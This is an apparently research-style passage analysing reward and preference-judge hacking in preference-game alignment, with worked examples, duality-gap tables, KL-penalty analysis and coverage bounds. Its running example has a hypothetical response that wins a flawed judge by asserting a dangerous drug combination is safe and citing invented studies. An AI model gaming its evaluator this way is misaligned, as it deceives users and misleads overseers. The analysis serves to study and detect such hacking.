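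A positive D does not by itself mean that a move hacks the judge. If the win rate is 0.9 under the judge and the true win rate is 0.6, D is 0.3, but the move is still an improvement. If the two win rates are 0.51 and 0.49, D is only 0.02 and the move hacks the judge, though it does little harm. The true win rate is the judge's win rate minus D, so a policy that wins 58% of comparisons under the judge is a true improvement as long as D is below 0.08.

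The closest equivalent of D for rewards is the signed proxy gap, which *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) defines as a policy's average proxy reward minus its average true reward. Wahi cautions that the gap is meaningful only if the two rewards share a declared scale, since changing the proxy's units or adding a constant to it changes the gap. This problem is especially acute for reward models trained on comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves that adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves every Bradley–Terry preference unchanged, so the data cannot determine where zero lies. D avoids the problem because both of its terms are probabilities of winning the same contest.

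D has its own drawback. It averages over prompts and responses, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If the judge overrates π' by 0.2 on half the prompts and underrates it by 0.2 on the other half, D is zero. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, avoid the cancellation between responses by defining the judge's error for each prompt as the root mean square of P̂(y ≻ y') − P*(y ≻ y') over pairs of responses drawn from the reference policy, which is the starting model. Their measure covers the responses that the starting model tends to give, whereas D(π', π) covers the responses of the two policies being compared.

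Estimating D requires an independent stand-in for P*, such as careful expert review. The experts would judge independent pairs, each with one response from π' and one from π, and 1,000 pairs would again give a margin of error of about 0.03. The judge's win rate is usually easy to estimate more precisely. Wahi points out that the independent evaluation is imperfect too, and recommends that a study state what the evaluation measures instead of treating it as an oracle.

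### A hackable judge and a hacked policy

A judge is hackable, with respect to a true preference and a set of policies, if the set contains a harmful move that the judge would approve. Whether a training run has made such a move depends on where the run started, how it searched and when it stopped. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

The judge in the three-response example is hackable, but training against it may do no harm. Response A beats both alternatives under the judge and under the true preference. A run that starts at "always B" and continues until no other policy beats the current one under the judge will end at "always A", which is an improvement under the true preference. If the developers stopped the run early, at the mixture of A and C, it would have hacked the judge.

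Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, mainly because it is symmetric. It counts a policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward as evidence of hackability, even if training would never find that policy. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it matters little that its proxy reward would give no credit for doing so. They suggest weighting cases where the two rewards rank policies in opposite orders by the chance that training encounters them, or ignoring cases where the true reward barely changes.

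In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) proposed calling a proxy hackable if optimising it produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. They also require the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, so that it is reasonable to optimise. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes the condition as J_r(π*_r̃) < J_r(π_ref), where r is the true reward, π*_r̃ is the best policy under the proxy r̃, and π_ref is the base policy. It describes this condition as less strict than the 2022 definition. A proxy can misrank many pairs of policies without being hackable, provided that the policy it ranks highest does at least as well as the base policy under the true reward.

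The same idea applies to preferences. A training run that starts from the reference policy π_ref and ends at π has hacked the judge if π beats π_ref under P̂ but loses to it under P*. Fixing the starting point matters more here than with rewards because preferences can cycle. In the XYZ example, even with a perfect judge, a run that moved from X to Z and then to Y would truly improve at each step, but its final policy would lose to its first. This would be a failure of the training method, not hacking, because the judge made no error.

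Some cases people would call hacking fall outside the pairwise definition. Wahi reports that a prompt change that adopted an AI judge's preferred vocabulary raised the share of a system's explanations that the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%, without making the system more precise at identifying defects. If the old and new versions are equally good under the true preference, the new version's win rate is one half, so the change does not meet the condition that P* be below one half. D would still be large, which is a good reason to report it alongside the yes-or-no verdict.

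### Two literatures, one word

A world model is an AI system's learned model of how its environment responds to actions, and the system can plan by trying out policies inside it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a learned model and the real environment exploitable if the order of some two policies reverses between them, so that π gets more reward than π' in one and less in the other. This is the 2022 definition of hacking, with two models of the environment in place of two reward functions.

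The paper proves the corresponding theorem, that on any set of policies containing an open subset, every non-trivial, non-equivalent pair of environment models is exploitable. The earlier proof does not carry over, because a policy's total reward is linear in the reward function but not in the environment's transition probabilities. The new proof uses small changes of policy. If some change raises the total reward in one model and lowers it in the other, a step in that direction and a step in the opposite direction give two policies that the models rank in opposite orders. If no such change exists anywhere, the two models rank all policies alike. The argument also covers reward functions, so the 2022 theorem is a special case.

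Restricting attention to a finite set of policies helps less here than it does for rewards, since the paper constructs a task in which the only unexploitable models are trivial or equivalent ones. The paper therefore defines a graded version, in which two models are ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε. When each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the paper derives the longest planning horizon at which this cannot happen. If the transition probabilities are off by at most 0.01 (in total variation distance) and the designer tolerates reversals of up to one point of total reward, that horizon is 11 steps. A model that answers one prompt at a time has no such horizon, but the graded definition is easy to adapt to a judge. If the judge gives π' a win rate above 1/2 + ε and the true preference gives it one below 1/2 − ε, then D exceeds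 2ε.

Game theorists, including Ding, use "exploitability" to mean a policy's shortfall against a best response, the quantity behind the duality gap. The calculation takes the payoffs as given and does not compare them with the payoffs the designers would have preferred.

"This policy is not exploitable" can mean that no rival beats the policy, but a reader may take it to mean that the policy has not gamed its judge. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, write that a policy with a small duality gap is only weakly exploitable in the preference game, and call this "a formal certificate of approximate alignment". They define an aligned policy as one that no rival beats under the game's preference relation, so the statement is correct by that definition. But they also note that this relation usually comes from a preference model, and their introduction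 lists reward hacking among the problems that make alignment urgent. A certificate under P̂ does not rule out reward hacking, because it does not involve P*.

The table sets the two meanings side by side.

| | Exploitable policy | Exploitable judge |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Duality gap of π | D(π', π), read together with the two win rates |
| Target of the exploitation | Weaknesses of π against particular rivals | Errors in the judge's preferences |
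| Exploiter | A challenger chosen to beat π | The policy in training, or any procedure that selects responses the judge favours |
| Preference functions involved | One, usually P̂ | Both P̂ and P* |
| Meaning of zero | No rival beats π more than half the time under that one function | The judge and the true preference give π' the same win rate against π, though they may disagree about other policies |
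| Data needed | The judge's verdicts on π against strong challengers, which give a lower bound | Verdicts from the judge and from an independent stand-in for P*, on responses from π' and π |

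## Can a policy have a zero duality gap and still hack the judge?

Yes, as an example with three responses shows. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether two common medicines are safe to take together. Response A gives the correct warning and cites the study behind it. Response B gives the same warning vaguely and cites nothing. Response H, written to win the judge's comparisons, says confidently that the combination is safe and cites five studies that do not exist. The judge is a preference model trained on comparisons between honest answers, where the answer with more citations was usually better.

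| Comparison | True preference P* | Judge P̂ |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A beats H | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B beats H | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The true preference ranks A first, B second and H last. The judge ranks H first, then A, then B. Neither preference contains a cycle, so what follows does not depend on cycles.

### The gaps of the three policies

The policy "always H" has a gap of 0 under the judge, because A beats it only 30% of the time and B only 10%, so a challenger can do no better than copy it. Under the true preference, A beats it 90% of the time, and the gap is 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8.

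"Always A" has the opposite problem. H beats it 70% of the time under the judge, so its gap there is 0.4, but nothing beats it under the true preference, so its true gap is 0. "Always B" has a gap of 0.8 under the judge, where H beats it 90% of the time, and 0.6 under the true preference, where A beats it 80% of the time. If no policy could produce H, "always A" would have a gap of 0 under both.

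These cases fill all four cells of a two-by-two table. In each pair of numbers, the gap under the judge comes first.

| | Zero gap under the true preference | Large gap under the true preference |
|---|---|---|
| **Zero gap under the judge** | Always A, when H is unavailable (0 and 0) | Always H (0 and 0.8) |
| **Large gap under the judge** | Always A, when H is available (0.4 and 0) | Always B (0.8 and 0.6) |

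Moving from A to H hacks the judge by the pairwise definition, because H's win rate against A is 0.7 under the judge and 0.1 under the true preference. The judge's error on this move, D(H, A), is 0.6. Moving from B to H is also a hack, because H's win rate against B is 0.9 under the judge and 0.2 under the true preference.

"Always A" appears in two cells, which differ only in whether a challenger can produce H. An evaluator whose search misses H would report a gap of zero for A, while one whose search finds H would report 0.4. The second value is the more accurate gap under the judge, but it makes a policy that is unbeatable under the true preferences look worse.

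### Why a test of the judge might miss the problem

The judge's preference between A and B is exactly right, so the judge will pass any test of accuracy or calibration that uses only those two responses. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with the same structure. In its data, one response always beats another, and a third never appears. Any preference between the third response and the other two fits the data equally well, so the data cannot reveal a mistake in those preferences.

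H only needs to be very rare in the test, not completely absent. Suppose the reference policy gives B 90% of the time, A almost all the rest, and H once in a million responses. A test set of 10,000 comparisons drawn from this policy contains 20,000 responses and has about a 2% chance of including H at all. The root-mean-square error that Hosseini and colleagues use would be about 0.001. The judge would look almost perfect, but the policy it ranks highest would still have a true gap of 0.8.

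Guarding against slim margins that noise could reverse would not help much either. Ahmed and colleagues propose doing this by training against the worst preference function within a chosen distance of the estimate, where the distance is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences for each pair of responses. Turning a 51–49 preference into a 49–51 one requires a distance of only 0.0008. Getting from the judge in the example to the true preference requires about 2.16, because the judge is wrong about H by a wide margin. A set large enough to include the true preference would also include preference functions that reverse the judge's correct verdict on A and B, since that requires only 0.83.

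### Following a training run from good to bad

Suppose training starts at "always A" and gradually shifts towards H. When the policy gives H with probability t and A otherwise, H beats it with probability 0.7 − 0.2t under the judge, and A beats it with probability 0.5 + 0.4t under the true preference. The gaps are therefore

gap under the judge = 0.4(1 − t)

gap under the true preference = 0.8t

On this path, each reduction of 0.1 in the gap under the judge, which developers can compute, adds 0.2 to the gap under the true preference, which is the one they care about.

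A run that starts from a weaker policy is harder to diagnose, because the gaps under the judge and under the true preference both shrink at first. Let a, b and h be the probabilities that a policy gives A, B and H. Under the judge, the best challenger is always H, so the gap is 0.4a + 0.8b. Under the true preference, the best challenger is always A, so the gap is 0.6b + 0.8h. The next table shows a run of online mirror descent, the basic self-play update, starting from the reference policy described above, with exact win rates from the judge and a learning rate of 1.

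| Round | A | B | H | Gap under the judge | Gap under the true preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% | 0.0001% | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 69% | 31% | under 0.01% | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| 30 | 99.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 91% | 0% | 9% | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| 60 | 58% | 0% | 42% | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| 70 | 16% | 0% | 84% | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| 80 | 2% | 0% | 98% | 0.01 | 0.78 |

For the first 30 rounds, the policy swaps B for A and improves by either measure. H grows throughout, but it starts so low that it has little effect in these rounds. After that, H displaces A. The gap under the judge falls in every round, so developers who track it have no reason to stop at round 30, when the policy is close to ideal. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports a similar pattern in a real experiment that used rewards from an AI judge instead of a preference game. The judge's reward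 kept rising on mathematics tasks while true accuracy peaked early and then fell.

The run in the table uses exact win rates for every response. A real run learns from the responses it samples, and since H has a probability of one in a million, the run might finish without sampling it. The policy would then avoid learning H through luck, not because of the duality gap.

The run's last policy also approaches the Nash policy under the judge, which is a convergence property that theorists value. Cai and colleagues argue that such convergence makes alignment the limit of a strategic learning process and not merely something observed empirically. In this example the limit is "always H", which is aligned in their sense even though its answer to patients is that a dangerous combination is safe.

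### Any pair of gaps is possible

The example generalizes to other numbers. If a policy always gives the same response y₀, then for any two numbers g and g* between 0 and 1, there is a judge under which the policy's gap is g and a true preference under which it is g*.

To construct them, pick a second response y₁ and set

P̂(y₁ ≻ y₀) = (1 + g)/2 and P*(y₁ ≻ y₀) = (1 + g*)/2

Let every other response tie with y₀ under both functions. Both values above are at least one half, so y₁ is a best challenger in both games. The gap under the judge is 2 × (1 + g)/2 − 1 = g, and by the same calculation the gap under the true preference is g*. The construction is valid because a preference function only has to make the two directions of each comparison add up to one, which does not constrain how P̂ relates to P*.

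The construction uses only comparisons with y₀, so the judge can match the true preference on all other pairs. It can also match on every comparison with y₀ except the one with y₁. An error on that one pair is therefore enough to produce any combination of gaps. In the worst case, the judge always prefers y₀ to y₁ while the true preference always favours y₁. The gap is then 0 under the judge and 1 under the true preference, and moving from y₁ to y₀ is as severe a hack as the definition allows.

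Real language models randomise and usually give every possible response at least a tiny probability, which restricts the gaps slightly. A challenger that always gives y meets its own response with probability π(y) and wins only half of those comparisons, so its win rate is at most 1 − π(y)/2. If p is the probability of the policy's least likely response, no gap can exceed 1 − p. When the least likely response beats all the others by the same margin and the others tie, varying that margin can produce any gap from 0 to 1 − p. The judge and the true preference can again have different margins.

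For the equal mixture of X, Y and Z, the limit is 2/3, the same as its gap under Person 1's preferences. For a model with 10^320 possible responses, p is at most 10^−320, so the limit is indistinguishable from 1.

The proof allows absurd judges, while developers fit theirs to thousands of human comparisons. A fitted judge will usually agree with people far more than an arbitrary function would, so a small gap under the judge may well go with a small true gap. But the reason to expect this is the evidence about the judge, since any value of the gap under the judge is compatible with any value of the true gap. The next section covers what evidence would be enough.

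### The indifferent judge

Suppose, as an extreme case, that P̂(y ≻ y') = 1/2 for every pair of responses. Every challenger then wins exactly half the time against every policy, so every policy has a duality gap of zero, the best possible value. This holds both for a model that answers every question correctly and for one that outputs random characters.

A judge could end up rating all answers equally without anyone intending it. Suppose an AI judge cannot tell two long technical answers apart and always picks the one it reads first. Evaluators who know about this bias would present each pair in both orders and average the verdicts. This removes the bias and leaves every answer with a win rate of one half against any other.

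Partial indifference in the judge shrinks every policy's gap. If the judge replaces a share s of its verdicts with coin tosses, each win rate moves that fraction of the way to one half, and the gap is multiplied by 1 − s. "Always B" has a gap of 0.8 under the judge in the medicine example, but a gap of 0.4 if that judge tosses a coin half the time, although the policy and its rivals have not changed. A team that switched to a cheaper and noisier judge could therefore report a smaller gap for the same model. A low gap needs to come with evidence that the judge can distinguish good answers from bad ones.

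### Why closing the gap can select the judge's errors

The indifferent judge produces a misleading zero because it gives no information. The judge in the A–B–H example is informative and still leads training to the worst response. The reason lies in the maximum in the gap's definition. A challenger's win rate under the judge is its true win rate plus the judge's error, so its margin of victory splits into two parts:

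P̂(μ ≻ π) − 1/2 = [P*(μ ≻ π) − 1/2] + D(μ, π)

The duality gap is twice the largest value of the left side. A challenger's true advantage and the amount by which it is overrated count equally toward that value. Against "always B", A has a margin of 0.3 with no error. H has a true margin of −0.3 and an error of 0.7, which add up to 0.4, so maximizing the left side selects H over A.

Searching harder makes the problem worse, even when the judge's errors are modest and random. Suppose every response truly ties with the policy, so the true gap is zero, and the judge's errors about their win rates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of 10 responses will have an expected win rate of about 0.58 under the judge, the best of 1,000 about 0.66, and the best of a million about 0.74. The corresponding gaps under the judge would be about 0.15, 0.32 and 0.49,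 all of it error. Taking fresh samples does not solve this problem, because the judge would make the same mistakes again.

In practice, the judge's errors are unlikely to be independent. A judge that overrates one answer with invented citations will probably overrate others, and training can exploit this pattern, so H is easier to find than a single lucky response. Gupta and colleagues call the general problem preference hacking. A preference model can give spuriously high win rates to responses unlike those in its data, and a policy that maximises those win rates moves towards such responses.

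Training closes the gap by adopting whatever beats the current policy. This improves the policy if the winning response is truly better, but if the response wins because of a judge error, the policy takes on that error, and the gap shrinks because a challenger can no longer use the error against it. In the A–B–H game, the gap under the judge is 0.4a + 0.8b, which is zero only when the policy never gives A or B. Not every flawed judge has this effect. In the earlier example where the judge exaggerated some margins, closing the gap led to the best response. The outcome depends on where the judge's errors are, which the gap does not show.

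A large gap is ambiguous for the same reason. "Always A" has a gap of 0.4 because the judge is wrong and needs fixing, while "Always B" has a true gap of 0.6 and the policy itself needs improving. Evaluators can tell the two cases apart by showing experts the challenger's answers alongside the policy's. For A, the experts would reject H nine times in ten, which would expose the judge's error.

For B, though, the strongest challenger is also H, which the experts would reject eight times in ten. The second-best challenger, A, beats B 80% of the time under both preferences. An evaluator who reviewed only H might miss this and conclude that B's gap was only an artefact of the judge, so it is worth reviewing several strong challengers that differ from one another.

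### A precedent in poker

Researchers who build poker programs face a version of this mismatch. Full-scale poker has too many situations to solve exactly, so a solver often works on a simplified game that groups similar hands together. *Abstraction Agent* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the program solves the simplified game, then uses the resulting strategy in the original game and plays all the hands in a group alike. A strategy can be at equilibrium in the simplified game and still lose heavily in the original game to an opponent who distinguishes between those hands.

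For that reason, *Abstraction Agent* scores a simplification by how exploitable the resulting strategy is in the original game, where a best response can use every distinction between hands. Exploitability can be much higher there than in the simplified game. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) tested leading programs against opponents built to exploit them in the full game. The programs that grouped cards lost an average of more than three big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), which is more than they would have lost by folding every hand.

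The corresponding check in a preference game is to compute the gap under P*, which developers cannot query at will.

### What a penalty for leaving the reference policy changes

Zhang and colleagues say in their INPO paper that staying close to the reference policy helps avoid reward hacking. It can help in the A–B–H game, but we cannot tell from the gap whether it has.

With a KL penalty of strength β, the policy at which training settles satisfies

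π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(P̂(y ≻ π)/β)

In the penalised game, each response's probability is its probability under the reference policy multiplied by a factor that grows with its win rate. This formula follows from the INPO update when the policy stops changing between rounds. Once B's probability is close to zero, H's win rate exceeds A's by 0.2, so the odds of H against A are the reference odds multiplied by exp(0.2/β). The following table gives the solutions for the same reference policy as before, with B at 90% and H at one in a million.

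| Penalty strength β | A | B | H | Regularised gap under the judge | Plain gap under the judge | Gap under the true preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69% | 31% | under 0.01% | 0 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| 0.03 | 99% | 0.04% | 0.8% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 0.02 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 0 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 0% | 99.98% | 0 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

The regularised gap, which includes the penalty, is zero in every row because each row is the equilibrium of its own penalised game. The true gap ranges from 0.01 to 0.80. A strong penalty keeps the policy from adopting H but also stops it from fully replacing B with A, while a weak penalty lets H dominate the policy. With β near 0.03 the result is almost ideal, but a developer would need information about P* to find that value.

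Munos and colleagues tried penalty strengths between 0.005 and 0.02 in their summarisation experiments and chose 0.008. At that setting, an advantage of 0.2 in win rate multiplies a response's odds by about 70 billion. Their judge may not have had an error as large as the one in this example, but if it had, the penalty would have done little to stop the policy from exploiting it unless the response was extremely rare to begin with.

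*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) says that the penalty coefficient "reflects the degree of our belief in the oracle", meaning the source of the preferences, and that developers usually set it by parameter search. These two remarks are hard to reconcile if the judge also scores the search. In the table, the plain gap under the judge falls as the penalty weakens, so a search for the smallest gap would select the weakest penalty and the policy that almost always gives H.

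Under the indifferent judge, win rates cancel out of the regularised gap, leaving only the penalty term, 2β times the policy's divergence from the reference policy. The gap is therefore zero only when training has left the policy identical to the reference policy, regardless of the quality of its answers.

Distance from the reference policy is also a poor guide to whether a policy has gone wrong. Gupta and colleagues object that the KL divergence measures how far the distribution of responses has moved, regardless of how uncertain the preference model is about the new responses. In their summarisation experiments, a policy trained with a standard reinforcement learning method padded its summaries, a common way to score well with a judge that favours length. Policies trained with their own methods did not pad, yet they ended up further from the reference policy.

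## What must be known about the judge before a small gap says anything about true preference?

A small gap under the judge implies a small true gap only if the judge does not badly underrate the strongest true challenger. Let μ* be the true best response to a policy π, the challenger that beats π most often under P*. The true gap of π is 2P*(μ* ≻ π) − 1. Adding and subtracting the judge's win rate for the same contest gives

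true gap = [2P̂(μ* ≻ π) − 1] + 2[P*(μ* ≻ π) − P̂(μ* ≻ π)]

The gap under the judge is the largest value of 2P̂(μ ≻ π) − 1 over all challengers μ, so the first bracket cannot exceed it. Therefore

true gap ≤ gap under the judge + 2[P*(μ* ≻ π) − P̂(μ* ≻ π)]

For example, if the gap under the judge is 0.05 and the judge underrates μ* by at most 0.03, the true gap is at most 0.11.

In the medicine example, "always H" has a gap of 0 under the judge. Its true best response, A, beats it 90% of the time under the true preference but only 30% under the judge, so the bound is 0 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. No gap can exceed 1, so this bound rules nothing out. The true gap is 0.8. The bound is higher because A loses to H under the judge, which makes the first bracket −0.4, and the inequality replaces that with 0. For "always B", the judge is exactly right about how often the true best response, A, beats B, so the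 error term is 0 and the bound equals the gap under the judge, 0.8. The true gap is 0.6. The judge's large error about H against B raises the gap under the judge but does not enter the error term.

The error that matters is therefore the judge's error on comparisons between the policy's answers and the answers that truly beat them, not its average error on a test set. A more relevant test would give experts the policy's answers, ask them to write or find better ones, and check whether the judge agrees that these are better. If independent reviewers preferred the new answers 80% of the time and the judge only 45%, the true gap would be at least 0.6, however small the gap under the judge. Agreement between the judge and the reviewers would be weaker evidence, since the experts might have missed the strongest challenger. To use the inequality without knowing μ*, an evaluator needs a limit on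 the judge's error that holds for every challenger.

### From test error to error against a challenger

Developers usually test a judge on responses from the reference policy. Let Δ(y, y') = P*(y ≻ y') − P̂(y ≻ y') be the error on one pair, and let ε be its root mean square over pairs from the reference policy, as in the definition by Hosseini and colleagues. The judge's error on the contest between μ and π is the mean of Δ with y from μ and y' from π. It is also a mean over pairs from the reference policy if each pair gets a weight:

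P*(μ ≻ π) − P̂(μ ≻ π) = mean of [μ(y)/π_ref(y)] × [π(y')/π_ref(y')] × Δ(y, y')

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the mean of a product is at most the square root of the product of the mean squares. Applying it to the weights and the errors gives

|P*(μ ≻ π) − P̂(μ ≻ π)| ≤ ε × √(C(μ) × C(π))

where C(π), the coverage coefficient of π, is the mean of π(y)/π_ref(y) over responses y from π. Despite the name, a high coefficient means poor coverage. It equals 1 for the reference policy itself. A policy that always gives one response has a coefficient of one over that response's reference probability, so 4 for a response that the reference policy gives a quarter of the time. If a policy never makes any response more than k times as likely as it was under the reference policy, its coefficient is at most k.

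Putting this into the first inequality gives

true gap ≤ gap under the judge + 2ε × √(C(μ*) × C(π))

With ε = 0.02 and both coefficients equal to 5, the extra term is 0.2. For "always H", ε is only about 0.001, but H has a reference probability of one in a million, so C(π) is a million. The coefficient of "always A" is about 10. The extra term is then about 6.2, so the formula correctly gives no assurance about this policy.

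### A guarantee for Best-of-Nash

Hosseini and colleagues use this argument to analyse two methods that need no training. The simpler one, Best-of-Nash, draws N responses to a prompt from the reference policy and has the judge compare every pair. It then finds the Nash policy of the resulting N-by-N game by linear programming and samples its answer from that policy. The method suits models that developers can only query, because it never changes the model's parameters.

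The theorem uses universal coverage, C_uni, the largest coverage coefficient any policy can have. If N is at least 4 ln(2/ε) × C_uni, the policy's true gap is at most 3εC_uni.

The main difficulty in the proof is that the true best response might not be among the N samples. Hosseini and colleagues therefore construct a stand-in challenger from the samples. It almost always gives the true best response if the samples contain it. The stand-in cannot beat the Best-of-Nash policy under the judge, because that policy is unbeaten among the sampled responses. The Cauchy–Schwarz step then limits the stand-in's true win rate to at most 1/2 + εC_uni. Replacing the stand-in with the true best response adds at most ε²C_uni/2. Doubling the margin over 1/2 gives a bound of 2εC_uni + ε²C_uni, which is at most 3εC_uni.

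The other method, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear program with repeated self-play updates on the same samples. Its guarantee is slightly weaker, at 5εC_uni, but the computation needed once the judge has given its verdicts grows roughly as N² instead of N^3.5.

### Four responses and two possible worlds

Hosseini and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any method, there are a judge with error ε and a true preference under which the method's true gap is at least εC_uni/(2√2). A simple example of their construction has four equally likely responses, y₁ to y₄, and ε = 0.1. It uses two worlds with the same judge but different true preferences.

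| Comparison | Judge | True preference in world 1 | True preference in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ beats y₂ | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| y₁ beats y₃ | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| y₁ beats y₄ | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Any other pair | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The judge is wrong only when comparing y₁ with y₂, by 0.28 in either world. The reference policy produces that pair, in either order, in 2 of 16 draws, so the root mean square error is 0.28 × √(2/16) = 0.1. A method that uses only the judge and the reference policy cannot distinguish the two worlds, so it must choose the same policy in both.

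| Policy | Gap under the judge | True gap in world 1 | True gap in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always y₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Half y₁, half y₃ | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Always y₂ | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0 |

The judge's favourite, y₁, has a gap of 0 under the judge and 0.28 in world 2, where y₂ beats it 64% of the time. If a policy gives y₁ with probability p, its true gap is at least 0.28(1 − p) in world 1 and at least 0.28p in world 2. Every policy therefore has a true gap of at least 0.14 in one of the two worlds, which is the lower bound for ε = 0.1 and C_uni = 4.

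Mixing y₁ and y₃ equally achieves this value, so its worst true gap is half that of "always y₁". But its gap under the judge is 0.14 instead of zero. Best-of-Nash would close the gap under the judge completely, which would be a mistake here if the developers wanted protection against the judge's possible errors.

The upper bound for the same example is 3 × 0.1 × 4 = 1.2, which rules out no possible value of the true gap. Hosseini and colleagues call their characterisation tight because both bounds are proportional to εC_uni, but the bounds differ by a factor of about 8.5. The lower bound applies only when ε is at most √2/(3K), where K is the number of responses, so the lower bound never exceeds 1/6. The true gap can still be larger than that, as in the medicine example.

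### Why pairs are harder than scores

With a scalar reward, the corresponding limit grows more slowly. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies the same task with a reward model whose root-mean-square error on reference samples is ε. In the worst case, every method earns at least ¼ε√C less true reward than some comparison policy with coverage coefficient C. The paper also gives a method that matches this rate up to a constant.

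The difference between √C and C comes from the number of responses in each judgement. An error in a reward model concerns one response, which may be rare under the reference policy. An error in a preference model concerns a pair, and both responses may be rare, so a test on reference samples is even less likely to include it. With ε = 0.01 and C = 100, ε√C is 0.1 and εC is 1. The first is in units of reward and the second is a win rate, so only their growth with C is comparable.

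Hosseini and colleagues see another difference. The scalar result involves the coverage of only the comparison policy, while theirs involves the worst coverage of any policy. Their construction does not establish that this is necessary, because with equally likely responses every policy that always gives one response has the same coefficient. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) supplies the missing argument. It proves that good coverage of a Nash policy is not enough under general preferences, even if the learner has narrowed the true preference down to two candidates. For any number of comparisons in the data, the expected gap is at least 1/16 under one of them. (The paper states this as 1/8, on a scale twice as large.)

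Suppose, for example, that the reference policy gives responses R and S half the time each and never gives T. R and S tie. In one world, R beats T 70% of the time and T always beats S. In the other world, R and S swap roles. Always giving R is a Nash policy in the first world, and always giving S is one in the second, but data on R and S alone cannot show which world we are in. "Always R" has a true gap of 0 in the first world and 1 in the second. The best hedge gives T with probability 3/7 and R and S with probability 2/7 each, and its gap is still 0.17 in both worlds. The judge's ε could be exactly zero in either world, because the reference policy never produces the pairs that compare T with R or S.

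A learner with a reward can aim only to do as well as the responses covered by its data, but a Nash policy must also not lose to responses the data don't cover.

### The bound for long text

Universal coverage has a simple formula. The coefficient of π equals the sum of π(y)²/π_ref(y) over all responses. This is a convex function of π, so its maximum occurs at a policy that always gives one response, where it equals 1/π_ref(y). The largest value belongs to the least likely response:

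C_uni = 1 / (smallest reference probability of any response)

With K possible responses, C_uni is at least K. The bound 3εC_uni is informative only when it is below 1, which requires C_uni to be below 1/(3ε). With an ε of 0.01, the bound can therefore be informative for a game with 33 responses but not for one with 34. The theorem is still correct for answers of 64 tokens, but its bound is vacuous because there are 10^320 possible answers and the judge's error would have to be below about 10^−320.

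The condition on N is just as demanding, since it makes the sample almost certain to contain every possible response. In the medicine example, it requires about 30 million samples. Best-of-Nash would almost certainly find H in a sample that large and adopt it, for a true gap of 0.8. With 100 samples, it would almost always find A, miss H and give the best answer. The gap of 0.8 is consistent with the theorem, whose upper bound here is about 2,900.

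The experiments of Hosseini and colleagues were far from meeting these conditions. They drew 64 responses per prompt from a supervised fine-tuned LLaMA 3 model with 8 billion parameters and used a preference model of the same size as the judge. With ε = 0.1, 64 samples would satisfy the theorem only for prompts with at most five possible responses. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared each method's answers with reference answers from the dataset, in both orders. The table gives the win rates on 100 prompts per dataset, with draws counted as half a win.

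| Dataset | Starting model | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% |
| HelpSteer2 (general requests) | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% |

The improvements over the starting model are too large to be sampling error on HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback, but this is less certain on TLDR. The differences between the two methods are well within sampling error. One model selected the answers and another scored them, so the results are some evidence that the selection judge's preferences are not peculiar to it. But two language models can share a weakness, such as a tendency to score confident prose too highly, and the experiments did not measure ε or any duality gap.

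In a further test on HelpSteer2, Best-of-Nash won 68% of comparisons, against 64% for choosing the highest-scoring response under a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the same data. The four-point margin is slim if the test again used about 100 prompts. A simpler rule, which picked the response with the highest average win rate under the same preference model, came within about three points of Best-of-Nash on all three datasets. In 73.8% of the samples that Hosseini and colleagues checked, that response beat every other one, so both rules had to choose it.

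They acknowledge that their methods may inherit the preference model's biases on prompts unlike its training data and cannot recover good responses that the reference policy almost never produces.

### Restricting the challengers

A weaker claim needs less coverage. Instead of asking whether any response at all would beat the policy, an evaluator can consider only challengers whose coverage coefficient is at most k. The earlier derivation then gives

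true gap against these challengers ≤ gap under the judge against them + 2ε × √(k × C(π))

In the medicine example, k = 11 allows a challenger that always gives A, but none that gives H more than about one time in 300. Against these challengers, "always A" has a gap close to zero under the judge and an error term of about 0.02, so its true gap is at most about 0.02. For "always H", the error term is above 6, which is too large to guarantee anything. The restricted bound therefore gives assurance only for the good policy, "always A", whereas the ordinary gap under the judge ranked the two policies the wrong way round, with 0.4 for "always A" and 0 for "always H".

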